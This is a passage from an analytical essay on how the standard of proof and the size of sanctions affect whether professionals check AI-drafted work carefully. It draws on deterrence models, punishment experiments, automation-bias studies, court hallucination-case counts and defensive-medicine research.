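| 50% | −2.7 | −47.3 | Avoid AI | 10.9 | −0.9 | Careful use |
| 75% | 13.1 | −20.7 | Careful use | 17.2 | 9.7 | Careful use |
| 90% | 18.7 | 6.3 | Careful use | 19.5 | 20.5 | Rubber-stamp |
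| 95% | 19.7 | 18.7 | Careful use | 19.9 | 25.5 | Rubber-stamp |

With a sanction of 100, a 50 percent standard is the best deterrent in theory, but it drives away reviewers who would have been careful. They face a 23 percent chance of losing 100 in return for a benefit of 20. At 75 percent, that chance drops to 7 percent and they stay. With a sanction of 40, the 50 percent standard works well, but a 90 percent standard makes carelessness so hard to prove that reviewers do slightly better by rubber-stamping than by checking.

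Each standard therefore works only for a range of sanctions. The smallest sanction that makes care worthwhile is the cost of care divided by the gap between careless and careful users' chances of punishment. The largest that careful users will tolerate is the net value of careful use, here 20, divided by their chance of punishment. At a 50 percent threshold, any sanction between about 18 and 88 produces careful use. The range is 23 to 289 at 75 percent, and 45 to about 1,490 at 90 percent.

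Heavy sanctions on weak proof scare off the people a regulator would most like to keep. That is a reason to demand more proof before taking away a licence than before imposing a small fine, regardless of sympathy for the accused. But demanding too much proof for light sanctions would leave careless reviewers with little to fear.

The example also shows Kaplow's point that a higher standard can increase the number of wrongful sanctions. With a sanction of 100 and a 50 percent threshold, nobody uses AI, so nobody is wrongly sanctioned for using it. At 75 percent, all the reviewers use it carefully, and 7 in every 100 are wrongly sanctioned. They accept that risk because they expect to be better off, but a regulator that judged its rules by counting wrongful sanctions would mistakenly conclude that the higher standard had made things worse.

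Kaplow describes a second way this can happen. Investigations often begin only after somebody is hurt. If a higher standard leads to more carelessness, more people get hurt, more investigations follow, and some of those will catch the wrong person.

### Checking too much

In practice, the reviewer decides how long to spend on each file, not just whether to check it, as the discussion has assumed so far. She often doesn't know how much checking a panel will expect. No settled rule specifies how many minutes a doctor should spend on a refusal that an AI system drafted.

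*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), the working paper behind *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), describes two opposite effects of this kind of uncertainty. Someone who falls short may escape punishment, which makes care less attractive. But each extra bit of care also reduces the chance of punishment, which can make it worth taking more care than the law is meant to require. People may take too much care even if courts are as likely to require too little as too much. This is more likely if the penalty for falling slightly short is large, and risk aversion strengthens the effect.

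A simple example shows both effects. Suppose a proper review takes eight minutes, and the reviewer loses 2 for each minute she spends, measured in the same units as the sanction. If she knew that a panel would expect exactly eight minutes, she would spend eight whenever the sanction was more than 16. Now suppose that panels vary, and that the time they expect follows a bell curve with a mean of eight minutes and a standard deviation of two. With a sanction of 100, her best choice is just over 12 minutes, about 50% more than the review needs. With a sanction of 20, she would expect to lose at least 23 or so by checking, counting both her time and the remaining risk of a sanction, so she spends no time on the review and accepts the loss of 20.

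A higher standard of proof can help in both situations. Suppose that under this standard, a panel does not sanction a reviewer who falls short of the time it expected by three minutes or less. With the sanction of 100, the reviewer now spends a little over nine minutes. With the sanction of 20, she goes from spending no time to just over seven minutes, because a reasonable effort now gives her reasonable protection. A standard that was too high would let her do very little, as the 90 percent threshold did in the earlier example.

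Calfee and Craswell also question the common advice to divide the penalty by the chance of being caught. If regulators catch one careless reviewer in five, following that advice would make the sanction five times as large. That can be too large when extra care already makes punishment less likely, and reviewers would respond by spending hours on files that need minutes, or by giving up AI.

### Panels that take account of how common carelessness is

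The panel in the example always began with even odds. The case of the two-second approval showed that the same evidence can meet a standard or fall short of it, depending on how common carelessness is. Kaplow adds that the standard affects how common carelessness is, because it changes what people do.

With a sanction of 100 and a threshold of 75 percent, every reviewer in the example chooses to be careful. The panel still punishes 7 percent of them, because it believes each was at least 75 percent likely to have been careless. All of these punishments are mistaken, since no reviewer was careless.

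A panel that knew this would stop punishing anyone. Some reviewers would then stop checking, which would give the panel reason to start punishing again. If checking is equally burdensome for all reviewers, the situation can settle where they are indifferent between checking and not checking. With these numbers, that happens at a gap of 10 points. The panel then needs a score of about 2.77 to punish, and a careless reviewer is about 20 times as likely as a careful one to produce that score. For that score to make the panel exactly 75 percent sure that a reviewer was careless, about 13 percent of reviewers must be careless. That share is about 5 percent under a 50 percent standard and about 30 percent under a 90 percent standard.

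Under all three standards, a careful reviewer's chance of punishment is then only about 0.3 percent, so hardly anyone has reason to avoid AI. The higher standard leads to more rubber-stamping instead. Demougin and Fluet's panel avoids this increase by ignoring how careful reviewers usually are. But that asks a lot of a panel whose findings can end a career, because it may have to declare reviewers at fault when it has good reason to think they weren't.

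Neither extreme is likely in practice. Reviewers differ in how burdensome they find careful review and in how conscientious they are, so some will always be careless. Few panels know how many, but a panel can have a rough idea. If it knows that nearly everyone at an insurer approves drafts without reading them, and it cares about avoiding mistakes, Demougin and Fluet's companion paper implies that it should make the reviewer prove that she took care. This would be hard on the few who did read their files, particularly if the software kept no record that they had.

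### Stronger and weaker evidence

The trade-off is this sharp partly because the two bell curves overlap so much. Better logs would move them apart. If the careless mean were 3 instead of 1.5, a 90 percent threshold would punish about 78 percent of careless reviewers and only 1.3 percent of careful ones. With a sanction of 40, reviewers facing that threshold would then switch from rubber-stamping to careful use. A regulator with good records can therefore set a demanding standard without causing rubber-stamping.

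Poor records have the opposite effect. If the careless mean were only 0.5, a 50 percent threshold would punish 60 percent of careless reviewers and 40 percent of careful ones. No sanction would produce careful use of AI at that threshold, because making care worthwhile would take a sanction of at least 51, and careful reviewers would give up AI at anything above 50.

Raising the threshold to 75 percent would not make a modest sanction effective either. The panel would punish fewer than 3 percent of careless reviewers, so the sanction would have to be at least 540, or 54 times the cost of care. In theory, rare but ruinous punishments can deter people. But a fine cannot take more than the reviewer has, a limit that Demougin and Fluet build into their model. Most people would also find it unfair to ruin a few reviewers when nearly all the careless ones go unpunished. If evidence is that poor,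 improving the records would probably do more good than any change to the standard of proof.

### As AI systems improve

Better AI lowers the effective sanction, because panels usually examine a reviewer only after an error has done harm. S is therefore the sanction multiplied by the chance that a case arises. If errors become a quarter as common, an effective sanction of 100 shrinks to 25. Reviewers still use the AI carefully under thresholds of 50 and 75 percent, but they now rubber-stamp under the 90 percent threshold. If errors become a tenth as common, the effective sanction is 10 and reviewers rubber-stamp under every standard in the table.

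A regulator could respond by increasing sanctions, or by testing reviewers with planted errors instead of waiting for somebody to be hurt. But it should first ask whether the checking is still worth the reviewer's time. The careful reviewer described earlier, who caught about one error a day when 2 percent of drafts were wrong, would catch about one every eight working days if only 0.2 percent were. That may be well worth her time if each error could cause a stroke, but it may not be if most errors only delay a small payment.

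The other change is that the reviewer loses more by doing without AI. If AI is worth 60 to her instead of 30, a 50 percent standard with a sanction of 100 no longer leads her to avoid it, because careful use is worth about 27 to her even after the risk of a wrongful sanction. Together, these two changes suggest that as AI improves, avoidance should become a smaller problem and rubber-stamping a larger one. They weaken the case for a high standard of proof, at least where checking is still worthwhile.

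The second change depends on the reviewer sharing in the benefits. If better AI mainly helps patients, through faster or more accurate decisions, and she is paid the same as before, AI may still be worth only 30 to her. Rarer errors would still make her less likely to face a panel. But if the regulator raised its sanctions enough to keep the effective sanction at 100, she would still stay away under a 50 percent standard. Patients would then lose more from her absence as the system improved.

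## Evidence on whether sanctions make reviewers more careful

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer weighs the effort of checking against the risk of punishment. They predict that a "more likely than not" standard gives reviewers the strongest incentive to check, but no published study appears to have tested this by varying the standard of proof for people who check AI output. The nearest real-world changes are the VA's lower standard, whose effect nobody has isolated, and American laws that made emergency doctors harder to sue. The rest of the evidence comes from laboratory games about punishment, experiments on accountability, and the court record.

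### Punishment experiments

In the formula for when care is worthwhile, both kinds of mistake count equally. Punishing 10 more careful reviewers in every 100 narrows the gap between careless and careful reviewers' chances of punishment as much as missing 10 more careless ones in every 100. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested a similar idea in two experiments in which participants could steal from each other. They varied the chance that a thief would escape punishment and the chance that an honest participant would be punished. Both errors weakened deterrence, but wrongful punishment weakened it more.

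Risk aversion can produce this result. An honest participant has less money than a successful thief, so losing the same amount hurts more. If reviewers respond in the same way, the threshold that deters best is somewhat above 50 percent. Suppose that each extra wrongful sanction weakens the incentive 1.5 times as much as each extra missed failure. The panel should then punish only on scores that are at least 1.5 times as likely to come from a careless reviewer as from a careful one, which makes the best threshold 60 percent. (The 1.5 is invented.)

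Other experiments let participants decide whom to punish. *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) reports one that used a public goods game, in which each member of a group can pay into a pot that benefits everyone but does better personally by keeping the money. Members then received information about what the others had paid and could spend money to punish them. The researchers varied how accurate this information was. Members punished a good deal even when it was worthless, and once it was appreciably noisy, punishment no longer produced high cooperation and left the groups worse off.

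Participants acting as judges in another experiment were more cautious. In *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015; published in a journal in 2018), Feess, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues varied the fine and the reliability of the evidence. The results supported their theory that a higher fine can make people less willing to punish when guilt is uncertain, which undoes some of the fine's deterrent effect. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that the judges cared far more about avoiding wrongful punishments than about avoiding missed ones.

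The contrast may have to do with who was punishing. Members of a group that has lost money have a grievance, and so does an employer that has just settled with a stroke patient's family. A licensing panel is more like the judges. If that explains the contrast, a fixed standard of proof matters most at work, where the person deciding is angriest and the law often requires the least proof.

*Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt* (Baumann and Friehe, 2015) also used outside punishers, but found that better evidence changed how often they punished, while the size of the sanction did not. The people deciding whether to take money responded strongly to the chance of punishment but not to its size. Sousa (2010) found that punishment could not sustain cooperation when it was unlikely to take effect. Both results count against relying on rare but severe penalties.

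Despite the titles, none of these experiments imposed a standard of proof.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Who decided how much proof was enough |
|---|---|---|
| Rizzolli and Stanca | Rates of wrongful and missed punishment | Nobody, since punishment followed set odds |
| Grechenig and colleagues | Accuracy of the information | Participants |
| Feess and colleagues | Size of the fine, accuracy of the evidence | Participants |
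| Baumann and Friehe | Quality of evidence, sanction, harm | Participants |
| Sousa | Chance that a punishment would take effect | Participants |

Rizzolli and Stanca come closest to testing how the standard of proof affects behavior, because they varied the rates of wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal, and changing the standard changes both. But a change of standard moves the two rates in opposite directions, by amounts that depend on the evidence. Kagehiro and Stanton varied the standard itself in mock trials, but they measured verdicts, and no participant had to choose how to behave under that standard.

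A more basic difference is that people in these games decide whether to steal, while a doctor reviewing her 150th file of the day may stop paying attention without deciding to. The threat of a sanction may do little to prevent that.

### Accountability and automation bias

Experiments on accountability test attention more directly. In the best-known early one, in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions afterwards missed fewer problems that the aid had failed to report, and followed fewer of its bad instructions. Accountability for a separate tracking task did not have the same benefit, and neither did accountability for speed, which is what the insurer's target of 200 files a day imposes.

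In a 1998 study of professional pilots, by contrast, Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers made that comparison after the fact, and conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more. Quite possibly, professionals already feel answerable for their work, so telling them again adds little. If that applies to doctors and lawyers, the students' results overstate what a sanction would achieve.

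How an AI system presents its advice can also affect how much people rely on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people used an AI assistant to help them judge whether sentences were factually accurate. They relied on the assistant too much when they saw its verdict with its evidence and reasoning, and less when they saw two of its answers arguing for opposite verdicts.

In a 2023 paper by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. They relied on its wrong answers less when being right paid more, and also when checking was easier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) draws on research of this kind to argue that checking must be less burdensome for a reviewer than accepting the output uncritically. However, checking a maze is simple, and people can tell when they have finished. An incentive probably helps less when a reviewer is already trying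 and cannot see the mistake.

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the recent experiments, reported in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. They asked 1,261 managers in human resources and finance to review and sign off five documents with planted errors. Managers in the same field saw the same documents, but the researchers labelled them as the work of an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee. The label made no significant difference across the whole sample.

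Among the 23 percent of managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational charts, the "AI employee" label led managers to assign about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system. Their error detection also fell by 7 points, from about 44 percent to 37. A result that appears only in a subgroup is more likely to be a fluke, and the experiment changed only how responsible people felt, not the consequences they faced. Still, it suggests that a sanction may have little effect on reviewers who think someone else is responsible for the mistake.

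The same managers were about 22 points more likely to ask for an additional review. According to SUCCESS, a business magazine, 98 percent of the study's control group requested one when it was free, but only 45 percent did when it carried a cost. A reviewer who fears punishment could likewise protect herself by sending every doubtful file to a colleague. That would spread the blame, but it would help patients only if the colleague read the file.

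A trial under way should help separate these effects. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, are testing how people use an AI forecasting tool when either they or a separate team are responsible for its errors. A second experiment will independently vary who takes the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI. Each experiment has a planned sample of about 400 people, and the trial is due to end in December 2027. The monitoring condition is the closest to how a sanctioning rule would handle evidence, but it doesn't include a standard of proof.

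### Answering for the process or for the result

A reviewer can be answerable for how she checked or for whether the decision turned out to be right. In *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation on accountability, Sluga asks which produces better judgement and whether the answer depends on the task. In a 1996 paper, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found that people who expected to explain their procedure made better-calibrated judgements, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right. People answerable only for results did not improve. One likely reason is that pressure over results makes people anxious without helping them see what to do differently.

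The distinction between being accountable for results and having to explain oneself isn't always clear. The students in Skitka's study did better when they were accountable for accuracy, which is a result, but they also expected to have to explain themselves.

Most rules for sanctioning reviewers are about process, since negligence concerns the care a person took. The standard of proof can change that in practice. If a panel infers carelessness from little more than the missed error, it is in effect holding the reviewer responsible for the result, and reading the file carefully protects her less. Requiring good evidence of what she did keeps the case about process, provided such evidence exists.

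### The count of court cases

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, is the closest thing to a running measure of unchecked AI output. He started it in April 2025 and added earlier cases back to 2023. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. The first two totals below come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the fourth from Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, and the latest from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

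| Date | Cases | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

Many of these people are not professional reviewers. Of the 1,492 American entries as of October 2026, Vaquill AI counted 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Britain has fewer entries but a similar mix. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 entries by October 2026, of which 64 percent involved people without a lawyer. Lee had known of only two or three cases in February 2025. He warns that some entries are only suspected cases, and that an entry does not establish that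 anyone used AI.

Penalties, or at least the largest ones, rose over the same period. In 2023 the lawyers in *Mata* and their firm had to pay $5,000 between them. By 2026 Irion and Egli owed $15,000 each, Sethi and Rounds had been barred from practising before the Ninth Circuit for six months, and the total in an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, had reached $110,204.38 (the database's figures include the other side's legal fees). *Who Checks the Citations* (2026) describes courts raising penalties because they thought lighter measures had failed to deter, and criticises the results as reactive and uneven.

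The typical penalty is much milder. Only 158 of the 587 entries for American lawyers record a payment above a dollar, and the median sum is $3,000. A separate field lists 116 entries as having led to a professional sanction. Some of the rest ended in a warning, and others were orders to explain that may yet lead to a penalty. If the chance of punishment matters more than its size, as it did in Baumann and Friehe's experiment, a few large sanctions may do less to make reviewers careful than a modest fine that nearly every offender has to pay.

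### Why the count cannot measure deterrence

Sanctions may work even though cases kept coming as the sanctions became harsher. The number of cases depends on how many filings lawyers draft with AI, how often the AI invents something, how often the lawyer misses it, and how often somebody notices and a judge writes about it. Only the lawyer's misses bear directly on whether sanctions make reviewers more careful. The figures below are invented.

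| Year | Filings drafted with AI | Drafts with a fake case | Fakes the lawyer misses | Missed fakes that reach the database | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 2% | 50% | 10% | 100 |
| 2 | 400,000 | 2% | 25% | 20% | 400 |
| 3 | 400,000 | 0.5% | 50% | 20% | 200 |

Between the first and second years, the number of fakes that lawyers miss quadruples, even though the share they miss halves. In the third year, lawyers return to their old habits, but the number falls by half because the AI has improved.

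Some of these quantities have certainly changed. Lawyers use AI far more than they did in 2023, though its use in filings is harder to prove, as Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* notes in its title. Judges and opponents now know what to look for. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses changes in how the main legal databases flag fake citations, which also affect how easy those citations are to find.

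eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth, since it should have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024 as well. This is a reasonable point, but the database can only include a case if a court addressed the problem when it arose. A judge who couldn't find a citation in 2023 may have assumed it was a typing error and moved on.

The count has recently begun to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The last figure covers little more than half a quarter, and older decisions are still being added. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so courts must have decided at least 33 of the added cases before October. The third-quarter figure may still rise.

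If the decline is real, sanctions are one possible cause, but Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. *Commit or Abstain* (2026) reports research that found no consistent decline in invented citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models, though the tests stopped at GPT-5.1, which is now a year old. Harder-to-spot errors, such as the false quotations described in Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026), may also be replacing invented cases.

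A better test would sample filings instead of decisions. Researchers could take a random sample of filings from many courts, run every citation through an automated checker, and measure the share of filings that cite something nonexistent. They could then compare how that share changed after a well-publicised sanction in the court that issued it and in similar courts that had none. Better AI would reduce errors in both groups, so a larger fall in the court that issued the sanction would suggest that the sanction worked. The comparison would still miss part of the effect, because lawyers everywhere read about cases like *Mata*.

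People who represent themselves could serve as another comparison group. They can use many of the same chatbots but have no licence to lose, so if the threat of discipline makes lawyers check their work, lawyers' errors should fall faster than theirs. Researchers would have to allow for lawyers' better research tools.

Isolating the effect of the standard of proof would be harder still. Researchers could in principle compare lawyers' filings in Washington, D.C. and the Seventh Circuit, where the courts disagree about the proof needed for inherent-power sanctions. But an invented citation or an admission would usually be enough under either standard to prove that a lawyer failed to check, so a careless lawyer's risk of sanction probably differs too little between the two to affect how anyone works.

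### *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* and repeat offenders

Neither side had checked its citations in a Mississippi case brought by Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer who sued the city of Aberdeen to be paid for his unsuccessful efforts to finance a solar panel project. In November 2025 the federal court could not find some of the authorities cited in the briefs and concluded that both sides had filed hallucinated citations.

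On 8 June 2026 Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case. ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* names them as Kathleen Wilson and Shauncey Ridgeway for Withers, and Kathryn Williams and Mark McClinton for the city. According to the law firm Steptoe, Aycock also barred Wilson and Williams, who came from outside the state, from the district's cases for two years. Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs* lists fines of $3,500 for Wilson, $2,500 for Williams and $1,000 for each of the local lawyers. Aycock called the case a prime example of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp when acting as local counsel".

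These briefs came more than two years after *Mata*, so the publicity about sanctions failed to make four lawyers check their citations. We can't tell from this case how many other lawyers it did persuade, because a lawyer who reads about *Mata* and checks her citations never appears in a database of failures. *Withers* is more informative about detection. Opponents have the strongest reason to look for fake citations, but a lawyer who doesn't check her own is unlikely to check the other side's. In this case only the court found them, and a busier court might not have looked.

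Repeat offenders seem to offer more direct evidence that sanctions fail. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited a made-up precedent, promised it would not happen again, and then did it again. *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026) reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected one that had more of them.

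In the Alabama case, though, the lawyer repeated the mistake before the state's Supreme Court had sanctioned him, and the campaign group's lawyers repeated theirs while trying to correct their first brief. Kumar sent the English regulator his second set of bad citations before the tribunal struck him off for them. These cases show that being caught is not always enough to change how someone works, but they leave open what a fine or suspension would have done.

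To learn whether sanctions make lawyers more careful, researchers would have to follow lawyers after their first incident and compare those who were sanctioned with those who were only warned. Judges reserve the heavier penalties for lawyers who lied or had a bad record, and these lawyers are probably more likely to offend again regardless of the penalty. A simple comparison of repeat rates would therefore make sanctions look less effective than they are. A fairer comparison would be between similar lawyers who happened to come before stricter or more lenient judges, but with 587 American entries spread over so many courts, there may not yet be enough such lawyers.

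## Evidence on defensive practice and avoidance of AI

Sanctions can make professionals defensive without making them more careful. Most of the evidence comes from doctors, who have worried about malpractice suits for decades. Defensive medicine is care that a doctor chooses mainly to avoid legal trouble, and it takes two forms. One is assurance behaviour, in which the doctor does too much, such as ordering unnecessary scans. The other is avoidance behaviour, which Newswise's *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits* describes as doctors distancing themselves from sources of legal risk. A reviewer could likewise spend far longer on each file than it needs, or stop using an AI system that would help her (defensive non-use).

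A malpractice suit is the only threat that lawmakers have strengthened or weakened often enough for researchers to study its effects. It is not quite a sanction, and an insurer usually pays any damages.

### Emergency doctors in three states

*The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) examines the closest real test of a higher threshold. Texas in 2003, and Georgia and South Carolina in 2005, began requiring patients who sued emergency doctors to prove gross negligence instead of ordinary negligence. Texas's term was "willful and wanton negligence", which the paper treats as the same thing. Courts typically read this standard as requiring that the doctor knew serious injury was likely and went ahead anyway. Georgia also raised the standard of proof to clear and convincing evidence.

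The researchers analyzed 3.9 million emergency visits between 1997 and 2011 by patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people. They compared the change in each reform state with the change in nearby states over the same years to cancel out national trends. They measured charges and the two defensive acts that emergency doctors mention most, which are ordering CT or MRI scans and admitting patients to hospital.

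| | Texas | Georgia | South Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of proof | Preponderance, unchanged | Raised to clear and convincing evidence | Preponderance, unchanged |
| Charges per visit | +1.2% | −3.6% | +1.2% |
| Patients scanned, in percentage points | +0.2 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| Patients admitted, in percentage points | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Only the fall in Georgia's charges was statistically significant. Georgia was also the only state that raised the standard of proof, but the fall could be due to chance. If none of the reforms had any effect, nine independent tests would produce at least one result this strong about 9 percent of the time. Scans and admissions did not fall in Georgia, so it is unclear what care doctors would have reduced.

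Even if the reform did reduce charges, the study cannot separate the effect of the higher standard of proof from that of the higher threshold for fault, because Georgia introduced both together. The statute still bars liability unless "clear and convincing evidence" shows gross negligence (Georgia Code, 2021). The same reform capped damages for pain and suffering at $350,000 until the state's Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2010. Bitterman, in *Is Georgia's Emergency Care Tort Reform Coming Apart?*, writes that Georgia's courts later weakened the new standard and found exceptions to it, so doctors may have had less protection than the statute suggests.

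Three states offer a cleaner test, but nobody seems to have published a study of it. According to *Sample Legislation*, a list kept by the American College of Emergency Physicians, Arizona and Utah in 2009 and North Carolina in 2011 raised the standard of proof for emergency care to clear and convincing evidence but left the fault standard at negligence. The Arizona statute, which King (2025) quotes in an opinion for the Arizona Supreme Court, applies the higher standard to every element of the claim, including whether the mistake caused the injury. Researchers could compare these states with their neighbours using the same Medicare records. Waxman and colleagues used Arizona as one of their comparison states for Texas. Presumably because of the Arizona law, they repeated the Texas analysis without the later years, and they got similar results.

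From April 2002, China's Supreme People's Court shifted the burden of proof to hospitals, which had to show that they were not at fault. *The social justice dilemma of liability allocation in medical damage* reports that some hospitals turned to defensive medicine after the change. Xi and Yang (2024), in *The Rise and Decline of the Reversal of the Burden of Proof*, link the rule's decline to the medical profession's lobbying over a new liability law in 2010. Neither account measures how much care changed, but defensive medicine is a plausible response because a hospital that has to prove it was not at fault has a reason to order tests that add to its records.

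### Military doctors whom some patients cannot sue

Complete immunity does seem to change what doctors do. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied the U.S. military's health system, where active-duty patients treated on a base cannot sue for malpractice. Their families can, and so can active-duty patients treated at civilian hospitals. The researchers compared these groups, and also followed what happened when base hospitals closed and patients who could not sue moved to hospitals where they could.

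Doctors' immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital inpatients by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of the working paper, reports that diagnostic testing was 22 percent lower among patients who could not sue. It also includes the caveats that military doctors are more likely to be salaried and that their active-duty patients are unusually healthy.

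If emergency doctors had responded as strongly, scans should have fallen by nearly 5 percentage points in Waxman's three states, where 21 to 23 percent of patients had one. In all three, the margins of error rule out a fall that large. The two studies measured different kinds of care, so they do not directly contradict each other, but the difference in their results needs explaining.

One possible explanation is that immunity prevents lawsuits, while a higher threshold mostly changes who wins them, so a doctor in Georgia can still spend years defending a case that she is going to win. This can't be the full explanation, because lawsuits also became rarer. In a comment in PNHP's *Will malpractice reform prevent “defensive medicine”?*, Don McCanne writes that malpractice claims in Texas fell by 60 percent after the reforms. (PNHP campaigns for public health insurance and regards malpractice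 reform as a distraction.) The extracts from Waxman's paper on the same page suggest that legal risk also motivates doctors less than they think. Doctors may be cautious because they were trained to be, and scans are easy to order.

### What doctors report

Survey results are much more alarming. In May 2003 David Studdert and colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties with a high risk of lawsuits. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Two JAMA Studies Indicate Malpractice System May Hurt Americans' Access* (2005) reports that 824 took part and that nine out of ten said they practised defensive medicine. According to the published paper, 42 percent said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up risky procedures or avoiding patients with complicated problems.

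Malpractice insurance in the state was in crisis at the time, and doctors who wanted the law changed had a reason to exaggerate. *Increased Perception of Malpractice Liability and the Practice of Defensive Medicine* criticises surveys for this reason and uses an unexpected legal change instead. It finds that even a hint of greater liability may prompt some doctors to practise defensively. The effect reported in the surveys is therefore probably real, but the surveys are a poor guide to its size.

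A 2015 survey of British doctors by Tom Bourne and colleagues is more relevant to professional discipline because it covered complaints, including those made to the doctors' licensing body, the GMC. More than 80 percent reported hedging, such as ordering extra tests, and nearly half reported avoidance. Depression and anxiety were most common among doctors whose cases had gone to the GMC. But only about 8 percent of the doctors invited completed the survey, and those badly hurt by a complaint were probably more likely to respond. Distressed doctors may also remember their complaints differently.

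The GMC had moved to the civil standard before this survey, so the survey can't be used to compare standards of proof. It does suggest that being investigated causes much of the harm, whatever the result. A higher standard of proof protects a careful doctor at the end of the process, by which time she may have spent a year worrying and changed how she works.

Professionals may also not notice a change in the standard. Katz (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, reports that doctors' fear of malpractice rarely corresponds to how strict their state's law is, and that they overestimate their own risk. The threshold calculations assume that a reviewer knows roughly how likely a panel is to punish her. If she is as afraid under a demanding standard as under a weak one, raising the standard will not lead her to use AI again.

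Both studies that measured behaviour looked at doctors doing too much. The evidence on avoiding hard cases, which is the closer parallel to avoiding AI, comes mostly from doctors' own reports. Only Waxman's study includes a change in the standard of proof, and that change took place in one state alongside other changes. The rest show the general effects of the threat of being sued or investigated.

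### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

A doctor's reasons to fear AI depend partly on how people will judge her afterwards. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave American adults a story about a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

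In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and added German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American courts use juries. They also questioned German laypeople, whose ratings followed a broadly similar pattern.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | American adults, 2020 | American adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
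|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |

Participants judged doctors most harshly for rejecting standard advice from an AI. Legal scholars had worried that doctors would be punished for following unusual AI advice, but when the AI recommended the unusual dose, participants judged accepting it no more harshly than refusing it. The penalty for rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7 between the two American samples, so it may not reflect a stable attitude toward AI.

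Participants also know that the patient in the story was harmed. If the doctor rejected the AI's advice, the harm makes that advice seem right, and hindsight bias would make rejecting it look foolish. Real doctors decide before they know the outcome. Neither experiment included a doctor who had no AI, so neither shows whether using it is riskier than not using it.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues had more than 1,300 people read about radiologists who had missed something on a scan. When the radiologist missed bleeding in the brain and the story didn't mention AI, 56 percent sided with the patient. The figure was 50 percent when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75 percent when the AI had caught it.

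Despite the last figure, a radiologist could lose fewer lawsuits with AI than without it, because she would miss fewer bleeds. Suppose radiologists working alone miss 100 bleeds, and every patient sues. At a loss rate of 56 percent, they lose 56 cases. Now suppose an AI flags 80 of those 100 bleeds, and the radiologists dismiss half of the flags. They still miss the 20 bleeds that the AI missed, and lose 10 of those cases. They also miss the 40 whose flags they dismissed, and lose about 30 of those, for a total of about 40 losses. On these invented numbers, AI would increase their losses only if they dismissed more than three-quarters of the correct flags.

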